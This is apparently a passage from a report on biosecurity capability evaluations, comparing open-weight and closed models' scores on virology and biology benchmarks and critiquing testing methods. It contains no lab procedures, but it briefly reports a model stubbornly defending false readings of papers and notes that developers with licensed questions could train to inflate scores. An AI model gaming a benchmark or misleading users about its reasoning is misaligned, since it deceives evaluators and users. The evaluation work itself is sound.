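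Reporting the best run instead of the average inflates a score. If a model's results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten runs will on average be about 4.6 points above its true mean. Comparing models by their best runs therefore favours whichever model the tester ran more often.

### Why published VCT scores disagree

In SecureBio's tests, the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on VCT, the highest of any model SecureBio had tested by April 2026. But xAI had reported 60% for Grok 4 eight months earlier, and later reported 61% for Grok 4.1. If the figures were comparable, Grok 4 would have beaten the best model SecureBio had tested by about 8 percentage points.

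The model cards partly explain the different scores. xAI used only the text-only questions for Grok 4, as it did in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), while SecureBio used all 322 questions. Because they tested different models on different questions, these figures don't show which model is better at virology.

The later Grok scores are harder to explain. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI lists Grok 4 at 55% instead of 60%, but doesn't explain the change or say which questions it used. It may have switched from the text questions to the full test. If Grok 4 scored 60% on the text questions and 55% overall, it must have scored about 53% on the image questions, even though it scored only 29% on FigQA. That is possible, because the two tests use images differently.

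Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on VCT and Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%. Both the Grok 4.5 card and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* describe VCT as multimodal, meaning that it includes images. This suggests that SpaceXAI used the full test, but the biology sections of the cards do not give the number of questions, the prompt or the number of runs.

| Model | Tester | VCT score | Questions used |
|---|---|---|---|
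| Grok 4, for other companies' software | xAI, August 2025 | 60% | Text-only |
| Grok 4, consumer website | xAI, August 2025 | 71% | Text-only |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI, September 2025 | 54.5% | Text-only |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI, November 2025 | 61% | Text-only |
| Grok 4, restated | xAI, April 2026 | 55% | Not stated |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI, April 2026 | 54% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | SecureBio, April 2026 | 52.0% | All 322 |
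| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI, 2026 | 65.5% | Not stated; described as multimodal |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI, 2026 | 67.4% | Not stated; described as multimodal |

The scoring rule may explain some of the remaining difference, because models score lower under SecureBio's strict all-or-nothing rule than on an ordinary multiple-choice version. The Grok cards do not make clear which version the company used. Several of them compare the model with the human experts' 22%, but those experts were scored under the strict rule.

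SpaceXAI's account of its safeguards is also inconsistent. In the first version of the Grok 4.5 card, it said it ran WMDP with the released model's safeguards in place, but in the later version it said it ran its biology tests without any safeguards. The WMDP-Bio score is 90.9% in both versions. The Grok 4.6 card also includes an internal test called "Biosecurity VCT", which could cause confusion. The model scored 47.8% on it.

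Comparing an open-weight model's score from SecureBio with Grok 4.6's 67.4% may therefore overstate the lead of closed models by an unknown amount. Open-weight models can also lose points because of how testers run them. Companies that host these models sometimes compress the weights to save memory, which can make the answers slightly worse.

### Questions that models may have seen in training

Anyone can download the WMDP questions and 80% of LAB-Bench, so open-weight and closed models may both have been trained on them. Contamination would probably raise open-weight models' scores more, making the lag look shorter than it is. The first open-weight model to reach a given score usually comes out after the first closed one, so its developer has had more time to collect web pages that contain the questions. This argument rests only on timing, and measuring the effect would require comparing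 scores on published and unpublished questions.

LAB-Bench has unpublished questions for detecting contamination, but too few to reveal it in a single category unless it is severe. CloningScenarios has eight, so one answer changes the score on them by 12.5 points. ProtocolQA has about 27 if FutureHouse withheld the same share of it, which gives a standard error of around eight points for a model that scores 75%.

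ProtocolQA has a related weakness, because a model that has memorised the original public protocol could spot the inserted error even if it had never seen the question before.

Unpublished questions are easier to keep secret when the model is open-weight, because a researcher can run it on a computer that isn't connected to the internet. Testing a closed model normally means sending the questions to its developer. SecureBio gives developers access to BioTIER on request, and Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model to do well on it. They withheld some prompts to detect this in future.

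### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison between an open-weight and a closed model should meet these conditions:

- The same tester gives both models the same questions, with the same prompt and scoring rule. If one of them can't process images, both scores come from text-only questions.
- The closed model runs without its developer's filters. If it still refuses some questions, the tester reports the refusal rate, the raw score and the result on the questions that both models answered.
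- Each model has its best reasoning setting, and either both can use tools or neither can.
- The score is an average over several runs, and the margin of error takes account of the number of questions.
- The tester records the date of the test and the exact version of the open-weight model.
- At least some of the questions have never been public.

SecureBio comes closest to this among the sources of VCT scores. Its dashboard publishes its own results for models from nine companies, so readers can compare open-weight and closed models without mixing results from different testers. The closed models it tests still differ in how much they refuse, as GPT-5.4 and the unfiltered GPT-5.5 did on HPCT.

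The condition about filters applies to comparisons of ability. To measure how much help a member of the public could get from a closed model today, the tester should leave the filters on and count refusals as failures. For an open-weight model, the score without refusals is the relevant one for both purposes, because users can train the refusals away.

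## Results on WMDP and LAB-Bench, 2023 to 2026

On WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, two open-weight models from 2025 score within five points of a leading closed model from 2026. The gap is small partly because closed models have little room left to improve on this test. Open-weight models seem further behind on harder tests, such as finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, but few testers have given both kinds of model the same LAB-Bench questions.

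### WMDP-Bio scores

Li and colleagues published WMDP in 2024, along with its first scores. Two open-weight models from 2023, Zephyr-7B (7 billion weights) and Yi-34B (34 billion), scored 65.5% and 76.3%, while guessing earns 25%. Li and colleagues used GPT-4, a closed model, as an upper bound. Their set of biology questions was larger than the one used later, so their scores are only roughly comparable with later ones.

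In December 2024, OpenAI released o1, a closed model that reasons at length before it answers. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that o1 scored around 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts. The article gives a single WMDP figure for o1, presumably for the biology questions, since it discusses biological weapons.

Several later open-weight scores come from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). To judge whether publishing the weights of Code World Model (CWM), a programming model with 32 billion weights, would add to the risk from models that anyone could already download, Meta compared it with three of those models. It used the settings their developers recommended and allowed long answers. Refusals hardly affected the results, since gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the WMDP-Bio questions, or about eight, and the other models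 refused none.

| Model | Release date | Access | WMDP-Bio score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 2023 | Open-weight | 65.5% | Li and colleagues |
| Yi-34B | 2023 | Open-weight | 76.3% | Li and colleagues |
| o1 | December 2024 | Closed | About 87% | AI Frontiers |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Open-weight | 86.4% ± 1.8 | Meta |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | Open-weight | 83.2% ± 2.0 | Meta |
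| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open-weight | 86.3% ± 1.9 | Meta |
| CWM | By May 2026 | Open-weight | 78.1% ± 2.3 | Meta |
| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | Closed | 90.9% | SpaceXAI |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b both score within a point of o1, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Grok 4.5 scores 4.5 points higher than Llama 4 Maverick, which means it answered about 57 more questions correctly. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but SpaceXAI and Meta ran their tests separately, and SpaceXAI has given conflicting accounts of whether Grok's safeguards were on.

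The table probably understates what open-weight models could do by late 2026. CWM and Qwen3-Coder are built for programming, the other two models in Meta's comparison date from 2025, and the table omits newer releases such as Kimi K3. CWM scored only about two points higher than Yi-34B, a general chatbot of similar size from 2023.

Comparing models with human experts is not very informative on this test. Even Zephyr-7B, a small model by the standards of 2023, scored above the experts' 60%, and CWM scored 18 points above the experts. But on SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers practical troubleshooting, Meta found that CWM scored 32.7%, almost the same as human experts (33.0%).

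### Saturation

On a saturated test, the best models all score close to a ceiling, which is usually below 100% because some questions have a wrong answer in the key or more than one defensible answer. Let f be the share of faulty questions, a a model's accuracy on the sound ones, and g how often its answer happens to match the key on the faulty ones. Its score is

S = (1 − f) × a + f × g

If 10% of the questions are faulty and a model matches the answer key on a quarter of those, its expected score is at most 92.5%.

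Suppose a closed model answers 90% of the sound questions on this test correctly and an open-weight model answers 70%. Their overall scores are 83.5% and 65.5%, a gap of 18 points. Two years later, a new closed model answers every sound question correctly and a new open-weight model answers 97%. Their overall scores are 92.5% and 89.8%, so the gap has shrunk to less than three points. The closed model may also have learned a great deal of biology that the test doesn't cover, which the scores wouldn't reflect.

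Lennart Justen, who helped build WMDP, found signs of such a ceiling in *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025). He ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 ten times on each of eight biology tests, so his results are easier to compare with one another than the scores in the table. Several models matched or beat experts on WMDP-Bio and on LAB-Bench's CloningScenarios. The best score on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test more than quadrupled over the period. But scores on WMDP-Bio and two other tests of biological and medical knowledge levelled off well below 100%, which Justen attributes to saturation and to errors in the tests.

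Justen also found that asking a model to think step by step made little difference to its score, whereas the extended reasoning built into some newer models usually helped. Such models could gain a few more points on a test where scores had begun to level off, although errors in the answer key would still limit how high they could score.

The cybersecurity part of WMDP has the same four-option format, and scores on it were still far from the ceiling in 2024. The top score rose from 68.9% to 88.0% in one year, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of the first monitoring report from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. But on biology, Grok 4.5 scored only about four points more than o1, which was released more than a year earlier.

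WMDP-Bio may still have some room to measure improvement. If o1 took the 1,273-question version, it got about 165 questions wrong, while Grok 4.5 got about 116 wrong, almost a third fewer. Nobody has published a count of the test's faulty questions, so it isn't clear how many of those 116 a perfect model could answer.

When scores are near the ceiling, a small gap can also mean a large difference in knowledge. Llama 4 Maverick scored only 4.5 points below Grok 4.5, missing about 173 questions to Grok's 116. If half of the questions Grok missed are faulty, and Llama missed those too, then the open-weight model would have made about 115 real mistakes, twice as many as Grok's 58.

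Overly easy questions also shrink the gap. O'Brien and colleagues found 405 WMDP-Bio questions that three models could answer from the options alone. If Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.5 both answered all 405 correctly, the whole difference between them comes from the other 868 questions, on which they are 6.6 points apart.

In Meta's comparison, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b were 0.1 points apart on WMDP-Bio. On BioLP-Bench, which tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, they scored 15.9% and 25.0%, with margins of error of about three points. WMDP-Bio can still distinguish CWM from gpt-oss-120b, but it is of little use for ranking the strongest models in either group.

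### Which questions still carry information

An overall score treats every question as equally useful. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, instead estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

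Here a is the question's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

If two models have abilities of 3 and 4, and a is 1, their chances of correctly answering an easy question, with a difficulty of 0, are 95% and 98%. On a hard question, with a difficulty of 3.5, their chances are 38% and 62%. The expected gap between them is therefore 3 percentage points on easy questions and 24 on hard ones. A tester would need roughly nine easy questions to learn as much about which model is better as from one hard question.

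*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies the method to 192 language models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Its analysis could predict a model's performance from only 1–3% of the questions, which suggests that most questions on such tests are redundant.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, combined item response theory with a classification of what the tasks involve to find out what AI can newly do. They concluded that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that some still separate models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. The connection with risk rests on theory about what an attacker would find hard, and test scores cannot confirm it.

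If recent progress is mostly on difficult tasks, averages over a whole test will make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. For example, on a test of 1,000 questions, both models might get the 900 easy ones right, while the closed model answers 70 of the 100 hard ones correctly and the open-weight model answers 40. Their overall scores would be 97% and 94%, but the open-weight model would be 30 points behind on the hard questions, the only ones that distinguish the two models.

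Item response theory also helps testers distinguish hard questions from faulty ones. Weak models tend to fail both. Better models do better on hard questions, but on a question with a wrong answer key they do no better than weak models and may do worse. The faulty question therefore has a discrimination near or below zero, so testers can find it and check the key.

### Where LAB-Bench still has room

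Models did poorly on several LAB-Bench categories when the benchmark came out. Less than two years later, Laurent and colleagues wrote that models had nearly saturated several categories or scored above human level on them. Ho and Berg went further in 2025, writing that the publicly described biology tests "have all rapidly saturated", including ones designed to measure practical laboratory skills.

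That claim does not hold for SeqQA, the category on DNA and protein sequences. The best model in Concordia AI's report for the third quarter of 2025 was GPT-5, a closed model. It scored 71.5%, compared with 79% for human experts, who had the help of DNA software.

Meta tested its four open-weight models on SeqQA with and without programming tools for handling DNA, and all four scored below human experts in both conditions. They also scored below the experts on ProtocolQA's questions about faulty laboratory procedures. On LitQA, which tests finding facts in research papers, models beat the experts when Meta gave them a search tool loaded with the relevant papers. Meta acknowledges that such an effective tool can hide differences between models, so LitQA is a poor choice for comparing what open-weight and closed models know.

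SeqQA and ProtocolQA are therefore the LAB-Bench categories most likely to still separate closed models from open-weight ones. The evidence is indirect, because the closed and open-weight scores come from different testers. Meta also used 82 ProtocolQA questions instead of the public 108. Of the ProtocolQA versions, OpenAI's open-answer one leaves the most room for improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex, a closed model from 2026, scored 43.8% on it, below the expert baseline of 54%.

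CloningScenarios is less useful because it is too small to show anything except a very large gap, and its human baseline is unreliable. In Concordia AI's results, two models, including the closed Claude Sonnet 4.5, beat the human experts on it. FigQA separates models, but partly by how well they process images. DbQA, which requires models to look up entries in biological databases, is still hard for them. Laurent and colleagues explain that models had little access to search tools when the test came out, so a higher score may reflect better access to databases rather than more knowledge of biology.

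Concordia AI is one of the few organisations to have compared open-weight and closed models directly, and its platform covers models from 15 developers. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the two groups generally perform about equally well, although the most capable models are mostly closed. Biology is the only one of the four risk areas in which open-weight models "score notably lower". Concordia AI scores both capability and safety, and the summary does not separate them here, so open-weight models could be worse at biology, worse at refusing harmful requests, or both.

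Results on BioLP-Bench suggest that at least part of the difference is in capability. In Concordia AI's tests, four models, including OpenAI's closed o4-mini, outscored human experts on it. The two versions of Grok 4 that xAI tested in the summer of 2025 scored 44% and 47%. In Meta's test, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released that summer, scored 25.0%. This gap of about 20 points is far larger than any on WMDP-Bio, but some of it may come from grading. Models write their own answers on BioLP-Bench and another model grades them, so a more lenient grader at xAI would have widened the gap.

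Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a similar contrast in cybersecurity, based on tests of 13 open-weight and five closed models under the same conditions. On CyberMetric, a test of cybersecurity knowledge, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and the closed Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 94.6%. On a set of simulated attacks, every closed model beat every open-weight one, and the best scores were 41.7% for closed models and 13.3% for open-weight ones. Two models can therefore tie on a knowledge test while one is much better at practical work. The size of the gap on simulated attacks may not carry over to biology, because cyberattacks require a model to operate software over many steps and biology questions don't.

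The Shanghai researchers also tested the models on biology. Overall, they could not rule out that most of the models had crossed a "yellow line", their term for an early-warning threshold, but they did not report this conclusion separately for open-weight and closed models. For the February 2026 edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues selected seven open-weight and six closed models, including Kimi K2 and GPT-5.2. This set would have been good for a biology comparison, but they updated only five of the original seven risk areas, and biology was not one of them.

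LABBench2 has much more room for improvement. Laurent and colleagues report the largest drops in performance on tasks where a model must find the right paper and then the right figure or table inside it. The models they tested read figures very well when given them directly. The new protocol questions use longer procedures, and some come from experts' unpublished protocols, so a model cannot spot the inserted error by remembering the original. In the new cloning category, a model designs a complete experiment and a program checks whether the design would work. This is far more demanding than answering a multiple-choice question, but the category has only 14 tasks, so each one changes the score by about seven percentage points.

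Scores on the new sequence questions also vary widely by skill. Models did worst at picking out or changing a short stretch of a sequence, such as designing the short pieces of DNA that start a PCR, and better at judging a sequence as a whole. An open-weight and a closed model with the same average score could therefore differ considerably on the skills a laboratory needs most. Laurent and colleagues discuss results for GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which are all closed, so a comparison with open-weight models is still missing.

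## Results on virology troubleshooting tests, 2024 to 2026

Closed models outscored the median expert on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in early 2024. By April 2026, the best model SecureBio had tested answered just over half of the questions correctly. Some open-weight models from 2026 also score above 50%, but on a newer set of questions without images, so these scores don't show which group is ahead. On three related SecureBio tests that allow a closer comparison, the best open-weight models are about level with a leading closed model in routine molecular biology, a few points behind on dangerous pathogens, and probably further behind on rare specialist knowledge.

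### Closed models on VCT

According to SecureBio, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. The experts averaged 22.1%. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, ahead of three-quarters of the experts. In spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. When o3 was compared with each expert on the questions that expert had answered, it beat 94% of them.

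Models outscored the experts without any special technique. Two that did, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, predate the models that reason at length. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also predates them, matched the median expert, according to SecureBio's Cai in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. SecureBio attributes the scores to text written by many specialists, and developers of open-weight models can collect much of the same text.

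SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it scored 52.0%, 8.2 points more than o3 had scored a year earlier. The best score had risen faster before that, by 10.2 points in the six months before o3. Models get credit for a question only if they judge every statement in it correctly, so the improvement on single statements was smaller than the rise in the score. On seven-statement questions, o3's score corresponds to judging about 89% of single statements correctly, and GPT-5.5's to about 91%.

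GPT-5.5 also beat every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio reports that only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. Comparing models with experts therefore can't measure further progress, although GPT-5.5 still gets almost half the questions wrong. SpaceXAI reports 67.4% for Grok 4.6, which would make the best closed-model score much higher, but the company has not described its test setup in enough detail for a comparison.

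One possible reason for the slower rise is that some developers now remove dangerous biology from their training data. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *SecureBio AI*, a review of SecureBio's year, that the organisation supplied lists of topics to filter out and that developers used them in designing several leading models. OpenAI has some evidence that mild filtering makes little difference. It roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction.

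Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours in open conversation with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. The model proposed experiments for a given set of samples and research aim that largely matched those in a real, then-unpublished study, and it correctly interpreted two of the study's figures. But it sometimes misread published papers and kept defending its false conclusions until the scientist pointed out the error. A beginner who relied on the model for troubleshooting might miss such a mistake, which an expert can catch.

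### Open-weight models in 2025

VCT scores start later for open-weight models than for closed ones. The developers' reports that give open-weight scores leave out Llama 3 and the original DeepSeek R1, so the earliest scores are for models from the spring and summer of 2025.

Meta tested its programming model CWM and three other open-weight models on the 101 text-only VCT questions. Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, scored 27.3%, and gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 40.7%. The two models scored almost the same on WMDP-Bio. Their 13-point difference on VCT is hard to explain by chance alone, even with margins of error of seven or eight points on each score. Llama 4 Maverick does not reason at length before answering, which may explain part of the difference. Of the four models, only gpt-oss-120b scored clearly above the human experts.

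Meta tested no closed models, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, compared the closed model o3 with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek's R1-0528. It used four SecureBio tests: the text-only VCT questions, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) and World Class Bio (WCB). The version of o3 tested does not refuse requests. On average, the versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained further for biology scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1-0528, which could browse the web.

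R1-0528, an updated version of R1 that came out in May 2025, the month after o3, was therefore probably three to five points behind o3 too. This is the best-controlled comparison of open-weight and closed models on these tests, because one team gave both models the same questions. Its main weakness is that an average over four tests doesn't show on which tests the open-weight model scored lower. It also leaves out Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, two strong open-weight models that came out after SecureBio finished its analysis.

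### Beam and the models of 2026

Most of the 2026 open-weight scores come from *Beam Model Technical Report*, in which Reflection AI compares its model Beam with 12 other open-weight models. Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection in 2024, and NVIDIA is one of its backers, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. The company announced Beam on 5 October 2026 and published the weights on 16 October, according to Deutscher's *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (2026). FutureSearch notes that Beam has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model, including for profit. Kimi K3's weights are also available, but under a more restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

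Reflection ran all the tests itself. Mynavi News noted in *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) that no third party had verified Beam's performance figures when Reflection announced the model. Reflection is an outside tester of the other 12 models, but it competes with their developers. It used the results to argue that releasing Beam would add almost nothing to the biological risk from open-weight models already available. Low scores for its rivals would have weakened that argument, so it had little reason to test them badly. Meta and OpenAI made similar arguments for CWM and gpt-oss.

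Like SecureBio, Reflection used all-or-nothing marking on VCT, HPCT and MBCT and set each model to its highest reasoning level. But Reflection ran each test three times, while SecureBio averages at least ten runs, and Reflection gave no credit for answers cut off by a length limit. It also counted refusals as wrong.

Reflection also had to correct a formatting problem that would have made some models appear to know less than they do. The testing software's answer template contains a dollar sign, which some models copied into their answers along with the chosen letters. The software treated these answers as missing, so Reflection deleted the sign before scoring. Meta had a similar problem with Llama 4 Maverick and CWM, and used another model to extract their answers.

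The table lists the main scores from the three testers. The dates are release dates, except GPT-5.5's, which is the date of SecureBio's test. A dash means the tester did not run the test or did not state the score in its written findings.

| Model | Access | Date | Tester | VCT score and questions | HPCT | MBCT | WCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | October 2024 | SecureBio | 33.6%, all 322 | – | – | – |
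| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | Spring 2025 | SecureBio | 37.6%, all 322 | – | – | – |
| o3 | Closed | April 2025 | SecureBio | 43.8%, all 322 | – | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | April 2025 | Meta | 27.3% ± 7.4, 101 text-only | 39.4% ± 8.6 | 41.8% ± 6.7 | – |
| Qwen3-Coder | Open-weight | July 2025 | Meta | 25.7% ± 8.0, 101 text-only | 33.2% ± 8.7 | 38.5% ± 6.8 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | August 2025 | Meta | 40.7% ± 8.3, 101 text-only | 48.1% ± 8.8 | 47.4% ± 6.2 | – |
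| CWM | Open-weight | By May 2026 | Meta | 23.8% ± 6.2, 101 text-only | 31.2% ± 7.8 | 32.7% ± 5.8 | – |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | Closed | April 2026 | SecureBio | 52.0% ± 0.3, all 322 | 64.7% ± 0.2 | 56.2% ± 0.5 | 53.2% ± 0.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 2026 | Reflection | 50.5%, 107 text-only (V2) | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 2026 | Reflection | 52.0%, 107 text-only (V2) | – | – | 38.2% |
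| Inkling 1T | Open-weight | 2026 | Reflection | 55.5%, 107 text-only (V2) | – | 51.8% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 2026 | Reflection | 56.4%, 107 text-only (V2) | 60.7% | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | Mid-2026 | Reflection | 50.5%, 107 text-only (V2) | 60.0% | 59.3% | 47.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Open-weight | 2026 | Reflection | – | 60.0% | 59.0% | 43.4% |
| Beam | Open-weight | October 2026 | Reflection | 52.0%, 107 text-only (V2) | 61.0% | 48.5% | 37.9% |

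The margins of error aren't directly comparable. Meta's are 95% intervals that account for the limited number of questions, while SecureBio's much smaller margins apparently do not. Reflection's written findings give no margins, but its VCT and MBCT tests are about the same size as Meta's, so its margins are probably similar, at around eight points for VCT and six for MBCT.

### VCT without the images

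GLM-5.2's 56.4% and GPT-5.5's 52.0% come from different sets of questions, so they do not show that an open-weight model is ahead in virology. Reflection tested GLM-5.2 on the 107 of VCT-V2's 279 questions that do not require images, while SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on the whole original edition, including the questions with images.

If GPT-5.5 did five points worse on the image questions than on the text ones, its text-only score would be about 55%, slightly below GLM-5.2's. If it did ten points worse, the score would be about 59%, above GLM-5.2's. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 separately on the original text-only questions and plotted the result in a chart, but GLM-5.2 answered a different set. Human experts scored 21.1% on the V2 text questions and 22.1% on the original test, which suggests that the two sets are about equally hard for people, though they may not be for models.

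The differences among the open-weight models are mostly too small to matter. Each model answered 107 questions in each of three runs, giving 321 answers. Beam's lead of 1.6 points over Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6 amounts to five answers. Even GLM-5.2's lead over the two Kimi models amounts to 19 answers, or about six per run.

Newer open-weight models do not consistently beat older ones at virology troubleshooting. Kimi K3 scored the same as its predecessor, K2.6. GLM-5.3 finished outside the top four, so it scored more than four points below GLM-5.2. Chance may explain this, but developers may also be focusing on other skills. Reflection built Beam mainly for programming and for agents, which carry out tasks with software, and CNA describes the Chinese models as Beam's competitors in that work. Getting better at programming does not necessarily make a model better at troubleshooting a virus culture.

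### Dangerous pathogens and routine laboratory work

HPCT and MBCT contain no images, so scores from SecureBio and Reflection are easier to compare. On HPCT, the test about dangerous pathogens, Beam scored highest among the open-weight models, at 61.0%. GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%, and Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each scored 60.0%. The five are effectively tied, since one point on this test is three answers out of 300. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%, 3.7 points above Beam.

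That gap is well within the uncertainty of a 100-question test. Reflection also used an edition from July 2026, three months after SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, and some questions may have changed in between. As a rough check on comparability, gpt-oss-120b scored 48.1% on HPCT in Meta's test and at least 48.3%, the lowest score of any model, in Reflection's. Between August 2025 and October 2026, the best open-weight score rose about 13 points from the 48.1% that Meta measured for gpt-oss-120b.

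The five models, each from a different developer, may have scored so close together because they learned from much the same text, or because HPCT is approaching a ceiling. Cai says that many of the biology tests SecureBio tracks are "pretty much saturated", but he does not say which. If HPCT is one of them, the 3.7-point gap in scores would understate the difference in knowledge. The refusal-corrected scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 suggest that models can score above 65%, but both refused too often for this to be certain.

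On MBCT, the two best open-weight models, Kimi K3 (59.3%) and Qwen 3.8 Max (59.0%), scored higher than GPT-5.5 (56.2%). Reflection used the August 2025 edition, so SecureBio probably gave GPT-5.5 the same 200 questions in April 2026. The three-point difference is about six questions, too few to show that the open-weight models are better, but there is no sign that they are behind. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the MBCT questions but scored above 56.2% on those it answered.

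Beam came first on HPCT but eighth of 13 on MBCT, with 48.5%. Five models scored about 52% on MBCT, and the five below Beam scored between 43.2% and 47.7%. Kimi K3 came first on MBCT but scored below Beam on the virology tests. The ranking of open-weight models on one of these tests is thus a poor guide to their ranking on another. A measure of the open-weight frontier takes the best open-weight score on each test, so it combines the strengths of several models. A person could do the same by downloading more than one, but would have to know which to use.

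### Rare specialist knowledge

The questions on WCB, the test of rare knowledge, belong to 46 research scenarios and often require combining findings from different fields of biology. PhD biologists averaged 14% or less. Among open-weight models, Kimi K3 scored highest at 47.9%, followed by Qwen 3.8 Max at 43.4%. Beam scored 37.9%, close to the scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

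GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, and three other OpenAI models scored higher on the questions they answered: GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%) and GPT-5.2 (56.2%). Each of the three refused about 16% of the questions. If refusals counted as wrong, they would score roughly 53%, 48% and 47%, and Kimi K3 would be level with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. Kimi K3 therefore trails the best closed model by 5 to 15 points, depending mainly on how GPT-5.2 Pro would have done on the questions it refused.

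Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and Beam have reported scores on HPCT, MBCT and WCB, and all three trail GPT-5.5 by the most on WCB. The contrast between rare knowledge and routine laboratory work is clearest for Qwen 3.8 Max, which scores nearly three points above GPT-5.5 on MBCT but almost ten below it on WCB. Beam trails by about eight points on MBCT and 15 on WCB. Kimi K3 trails by 5.3 points on WCB, barely more than on HPCT.

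Model size is a plausible reason for this pattern, because a larger model can store more of the facts that appear only a few times in its training text. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model on WCB, has 2.8 trillion weights, more than five times as many as Beam. But OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its closed models, and Beam's focus on programming could also explain its low score.

The way testers mark WCB is a reason for caution. The answers are free-form, and Reflection used a jury of Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b to mark them, counting an answer as correct if at least two of the three accepted it. All three were also among the models tested, and Kimi K2.6 is closely related to the winner. Bias toward related models can't fully explain the ranking, because Qwen 3.8 Max came second with no related model on the jury. But a jury stricter than SecureBio's grader would overstate how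 far every open-weight model trails GPT-5.5, and a more lenient one would understate it. Differences in marking matter much less on MBCT and HPCT, where an answer either matches the key or doesn't.

The closed models may therefore have a larger lead on rare knowledge than on routine troubleshooting, but the evidence is only moderate. It would be much stronger if the same tester had marked the answers of both the open and closed models.

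### Scores that are missing

No open-weight model in these comparisons has a score on VCT questions with images. Beam and gpt-oss accept only text, and Meta and Reflection left out the image questions for every model they tested. The open-weight VCT results therefore don't show whether a model can work out from a photograph why an experiment failed.

No tester that doesn't develop its own models has published a VCT score in a written assessment for Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max, Inkling 1T or Beam. SecureBio's last detailed assessment dates from April 2026, before most of these models came out. SecureBio may have added some of them to its dashboard since then.

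Independent scores would also settle doubts about whether a developer had access to the questions. Mueller and Donoughe describe HPCT, MBCT and WCB as non-public, which makes it unlikely that models learned the answers from the web. But SecureBio licenses its tests to AI developers, so a developer that reports its own score may have the questions and answer key. Nothing suggests that Reflection trained Beam on them.

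The data on closed models is also incomplete. The written reports include no closed model's score on VCT-V2, and GPT-5.5, a reference point, dates from April 2026, months before Kimi K3 and Beam came out. A closed model from the second half of the year might be well ahead of Kimi K3 and Beam. Testing one on the 107 text-only questions, with its filters off, would provide a direct comparison, which is not possible with the existing VCT scores.

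## How far further training and web browsing raise an open-weight model's scores

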